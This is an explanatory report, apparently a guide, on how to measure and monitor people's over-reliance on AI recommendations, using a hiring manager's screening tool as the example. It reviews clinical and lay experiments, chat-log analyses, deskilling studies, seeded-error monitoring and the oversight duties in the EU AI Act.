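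The researchers had defined a change of about 5 points or less as negligible. In a follow-up analysis comparing the explanation with basic data alone, they estimated only a 35% probability that the effect was that small. It is therefore accurate to say that they found no improvement, but not that the explanation had no effect.

The company should likewise decide in advance how large a rise would matter. If it chooses 5 points, it can call the summary harmless only when the whole interval lies below +5. To show that the summary makes no important difference in either direction, it needs the whole interval to lie between −5 and +5. That would take about 2,100 independent judgements per group if the true effect were zero, more than five times the number in the original plan.

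### AI models as stand-ins for people

A company may want to save money by using AI models instead of human participants, but collecting more judgements from models doesn't improve the estimate for people. Lukassen and colleagues, for example, collected 2,730 judgements, all from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. More judgements make the estimate more precise only for those two models.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, make a more limited case for stand-ins. They argue that models may rank displays in the same order as people do, even if their scores differ. They compare this to two badly adjusted thermometers, which can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. The order is certain to hold if

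difference between the model's errors for the two displays < difference between people's results for the two displays

Suppose people accept 50% of wrong recommendations without a summary and 60% with one. If a model accepts 30% without the summary and 38% with it, it underestimates people's rates by 20 and 22 points but still ranks the two displays correctly. If it accepts 30% and 25%, perhaps because it checks every claim in the summary against the file, it underestimates the rates by 20 and 35 points and wrongly ranks the display with the summary as better. The company can't tell whether the model's ranking is correct without testing people.

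Kenny and colleagues gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies. In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a prediction program. Twelve models tended towards the human ranking of the explanations, but only five did so reliably when the researchers resampled the models' responses.

Even that test is lenient, because three displays have only six possible orders, so a model guessing at random would match the human ranking one time in six. The researchers also treated the human ranking as certain. In their study of teaching, people had scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% with three kinds of material, and with gaps that small, repeating the study might produce a different order. Kenny and colleagues present stand-ins as an addition to tests with people, not a replacement.

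Models used in place of human readers are also likely to fail at this question. People over-rely on AI summaries partly because checking them takes effort, but a model that receives the file and the summary together saves no time by skipping one of them.

Training a simulator on people's real decisions can make it a better stand-in for readers. Shu and colleagues trained one to predict people's judgements of whether posts were written by humans or AI, a task where an ordinary language model had proved a poor substitute. Its accuracy came within two percentage points of 72.9%, which they estimate is the best possible without knowing who was answering. That estimate rests on only about four decisions for each post and set of hints, and the result covers only this one task.

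The company can still use models to prepare the experiment, but the estimate of false acceptance has to come from people. Models can find unclear instructions, planted errors that are too obvious, and files with two defensible answers. They can also help reduce twenty possible wordings of the summary to two or three worth testing.

### A checklist for judging a published study

| Question | Warning sign |
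|---|---|
| What did the comparison group see? | No answer-only group, so the effect of the AI's answer and the effect of the display are mixed |
| Did anything else differ between groups? | A different model, different questions, or an extra wait or button |
| Does the study report right and wrong answers separately? | Only trust, agreement or overall accuracy |
| Where did the wrong answers come from? | Nobody checked planted errors, or they contradict the rest of the text |
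| How often was the AI wrong, and did participants know? | Half the answers were wrong, but the conclusions are about everyday use |
| Could participants have found the errors? | They had no access to the evidence, but the researchers blame careless reading |
| What did participants earn, and for what? | No mention of payment, or a bonus that people could earn by accepting everything |
| Did they answer before seeing the AI's answer? | The study does not say which cases each rate covers |
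| How many people and how many different wrong answers were there? | Thousands of judgements from a few people, or about a handful of questions |
| Does the analysis allow for repeated judgements by one person? | It treats every judgement as a separate person |
| Did the researchers test whether the display's effect differed between right and wrong answers? | One effect was significant and the other was not, and they conclude that the two differ |
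| Did they name the main comparison in advance? | The headline result comes from a subgroup or one of many outcomes |
| If they claim no effect, how wide is the interval? | No interval, or one that includes effects large enough to matter |
| Did every group lose a similar number of participants? | Very uneven groups, with no explanation |
| Who were the participants? | AI models, but the conclusions are about people |

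## Testing with experts and watching real use

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people online to judge unfamiliar material for about an hour or less. The manager has screened applicants for years, her decisions affect real people, and she will use the display for months. She may notice errors that online participants miss, or she may get so used to the AI that she stops checking for them. Researchers have studied the effect of expertise much more than the effects of real stakes or long use.

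### Physicians who receive wrong advice

In a trial registered as *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

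*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians' diagnostic reasoning scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Reviewers scored the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

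The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and did as well as she would have alone could still score below a colleague who received a correct one. The trial therefore shows that physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice, even after training, but it doesn't show how much worse they do than with no advice.

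The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The 72 AI-trained physicians could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

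This is encouraging because the traffic light, unlike a fixed disclaimer, could differ between right and wrong recommendations. But the physicians received both additions together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Other models may also detect errors that someone inserted more easily than errors that language models tend to make themselves.

### Whether expertise protects

The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

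| Experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Here too, the study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading.

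Wrong AI predictions appeared to mislead physicians much less than lay people in Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. When they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points if the AI was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. Adding a written explanation from a language model made both changes larger, at +13.4 and −21.1 points. In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in diagnoses for images of many skin conditions, and wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy.

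The physicians' result is weaker evidence than it looks. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have had the same score. The researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis to show whether expertise protected them.

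They did compare the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task, and found that more students were "deferential", meaning they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. But people can also get those cases wrong because they lack the knowledge. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so at an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, about three in four would have counted as deferential even if they had ignored the AI completely.

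Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose 8 points less with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The study also made a comparison missing from the experiments on answering first, by randomly assigning people either to decide before seeing the AI's prediction or to see it straight away and then reconsider with it hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment. Among physicians shown written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Xu and colleagues take this as clear evidence for letting clinicians decide first, but the finding depends on the same doubtful measure.

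In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists benefited from step-by-step reasoning. The 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

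| | Little or no explanation | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy over working alone, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases both when the explanation was right and when it was wrong. Following the list means adopting its top diagnosis.

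In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or none, but they followed more of the right ones. This is an improvement in judgement, though it seems slightly different from the study's conclusion that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. In the lay experiments, by contrast, reasoning raised acceptance of wrong answers too.

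However, the advice was not equally accurate in each group. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave little explanation. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The percentages suggest that about eight cases remained, too few to establish whether the format itself made the difference.

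Showing readers alternatives may not make them more critical. The researchers suggest that radiologists treated the list of five diagnoses as complete and stopped looking for others.

Experts can also trust an AI too little. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, including those who could see its advice. An article in Medical Economics describes highly trained experts as the most reluctant to follow algorithms. A company that tests its display on experienced managers should therefore look as closely at the right recommendations they reject as at the wrong ones they accept.

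### Screening real proposals

The closest study to the manager's work is a field experiment with MIT Solve, which selects early-stage innovations to support. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 innovations, for a total of 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written justifications. Only 72 of the evaluators were experts and the other 156 were community screeners, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024).

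Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Evaluators screened better with AI than alone, whether they saw only its recommendations or its justifications as well. Adding justifications made evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions further. The researchers also found signs that justifications may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

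In a 2024 conference version, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues report that the justifications significantly affected subjective assessments at every level of expertise. This fits the idea that experts need something they can check a claim against, as a radiologist can with a scan. Even an expert can't look up whether an untested idea will succeed.

The quality result needs some caution for the same reason. Nobody knows at the screening stage which innovations will work, so any score for the decisions depends on the standard the researchers chose. A bias against unconventional ideas would be especially hard to discover later, because rejected ideas rarely get a second chance. The manager faces the same difficulty with the warehouse supervisor, whose career does not follow the usual path into logistics.

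### What experts do with separate pieces of information

Doctors in intensive care often make decisions when no one can say what the right answer is at the time. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Doctors must choose how much fluid to give, whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure, and when to remove fluid, and each treatment can also do harm.

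The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they treated complex cases on screen. The displays combined eight kinds of AI information, which the researchers call reasoning cues, including unusual features of the case, what other physicians had done, and a recommended plan. In one display, the physician chose a plan and saw the predicted risk that the patient would need a second-line drug, along with how often similar patients had received that plan.

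Some cues helped physicians resolve a contradiction, some led them to consider an alternative, and others gave them a preference for a plan. Physicians valued information that added to what they knew about the parts of treatment on which doctors differ. The study did not measure whether their decisions improved, so it can't show that expertise protected them from wrong cues.

It does suggest asking experts in a trial which item on the screen changed their mind, and how. A record that the manager rejected an applicant can't show whether she followed the recommendation or noticed the gap in 2023 because the display pointed it out.

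### What conversation logs show

Logs record what people do when no experimenter is present. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. The conversations came from two collections, one of conversations that users had shared publicly and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to donate.

A language model classed each reply to a checkable claim or recommendation as accepting, checking or challenging. Checking meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" Challenging meant disputing the answer or proposing another. Overall, 28.7% of replies were classed as checking or challenging (30.3% in the publicly shared conversations and 25.2% in the donated ones).

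The analysis covers only answers that users replied to, so this figure is not the share of all AI answers that people question. It leaves out cases where the user stopped writing, whether because they were satisfied, gave up or went to look elsewhere. People may also be more likely to share conversations in which the chatbot made a mistake. In a sample, one human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

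Users were generally more likely both to check and to challenge answers that expressed uncertainty or appealed to an outside authority. In conversations about technical help, expressions of uncertainty were more strongly associated with checking than with challenging. In searches for information, visible reasoning traces were more strongly associated with challenging. A trace may have helped users find something to dispute, but a model may also produce more reasoning on difficult questions, where its answers are more likely to be wrong, and the logs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

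Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations, so many users could be questioning almost nothing despite the average of 28.7%. When users asked for confirmation, they asked the system that had made the claim.

A company's own product can record more than these collections did, including the reader's final decision and clicks on sources. These records still need careful interpretation.

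| What the log records | Tempting conclusion | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The manager accepts within five seconds | She did not check | She had already read the file on paper |
| She asks for a source | She doubts the answer | She needs the source for her notes |
| She opens a link | She verified the claim | She glanced at the page and closed it |
| She accepts and moves on | She agrees | She phones a referee the next day and changes her mind |

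Because logs don't show what a reader privately believes, a company can ask her about a few decisions soon afterwards, while she remembers them, and compare her reasons with the record.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. Software could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which the researchers call compelling evidence that physicians had not directly adopted AI text. The result makes widespread copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot influenced physicians' decisions. A physician can change one important decision because of an AI's suggestion and still write the note in her usual style.

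### After the AI is taken away

Someone who uses AI advice for months may get worse at working without it, or may learn from it. To find out, researchers have to test people later without the AI. The medical trials above did not do this, and there is little evidence about the lasting effects of AI-written reasoning or summaries. Two studies of other kinds of AI assistance suggest what to look for.

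*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors may have become less attentive without the software's prompts, but the comparison was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could also explain part of the fall.

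*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not report having learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

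Neither result transfers directly to the manager, because she already knows how to screen applicants and a paragraph about a CV differs from a solved equation or a box around a growth. Still, the colonoscopy study makes a loss of skill plausible even among experienced professionals, and the school experiment suggests that the form of the help matters. A company can test for a loss of skill by having managers judge a set of files without AI before the product arrives, and a similar set, also without AI, several months later. Managers who have not used the product should judge both sets too, because judgement can change for other reasons. If the company records the managers' confidence each time, it can see whether they notice any decline.

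### A monitoring routine

Once the display is in use, the company can watch for over-reliance in three ways, none of which is reliable alone. For agents, *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also discusses steering and real-time monitoring, and argues that oversight takes more than putting a person in the loop.

**Seeded errors.** The company adds files with known wrong recommendations to the ordinary queue and counts how many of those recommendations managers accept. The files should describe invented applicants, and the software must remove them before anyone sends a letter. Airport security uses a similar method when it adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags.

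If managers accept 22 of 40 seeded errors, the false acceptance rate is 55%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 69%. With an interval that wide, the company shouldn't read much into a change of a few points between quarters. The rate will also be misleading if the seeded errors are easier to find than the AI's own, or if managers are more careful because they know about the test. If the company rewards managers only for catching errors, they can do well by rejecting everything, so it should also seed correct recommendations.

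Readers can learn almost nothing from the share of recommendations that managers override unless it is split by whether the recommendations were correct, as these two invented teams show. Each team handled 1,000 recommendations, 200 of which were wrong, and overrode 100.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
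| False acceptance rate | 60% | 90% |
| Correct acceptance rate | 97.5% | 90% |

Both teams have an override rate of 10%, but Team B can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. To see the difference, the company can have a second person reread a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The sample must include accepted recommendations, because reviewing only the overrides would miss the 120 wrong recommendations that Team A accepted and the 180 that Team B accepted.

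The second reader can also be wrong, and a manager may have had a good reason that the file doesn't mention, such as something they learned on a phone call.

**Periodic unaided cases.** For perhaps one file in twenty, the software withholds its recommendation until the manager has decided. The company can then see whether managers' own judgement is changing, and the managers get some practice. With ten of these files a quarter, a manager who gets seven right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 40% to 89%, so the company can draw conclusions about a large team but hardly about one person.

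Managers may also try harder when they notice that the recommendation is missing, which would hide a loss of attention in everyday use. If the quarter's files are harder than usual, the managers' skill will appear to have declined. Reusing a few files of known difficulty with different managers helps to distinguish harder files from a decline in skill.

Comparing the measures can show more than any one of them alone. If managers judge files without the AI as well as ever but accept more seeded errors, they still have the skill but are probably not using it, so links that make checking quicker may help. If their judgement without the AI has declined too, they may need more practice working without it. These measures also monitor employees, so the company should tell them what it records and use the results to improve the display before using them to judge anyone.

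### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output (the Act's term for this is automation bias), particularly when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

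The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so it covers the manager's system if the company uses it in the EU. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

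Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of over-reliance, but it sets no maximum false acceptance rate and does not prescribe a test. That awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan scored 14 points lower with flawed advice even though they had taken a course on evaluating AI critically. A company that wants to know whether its overseers catch errors will have to test them.
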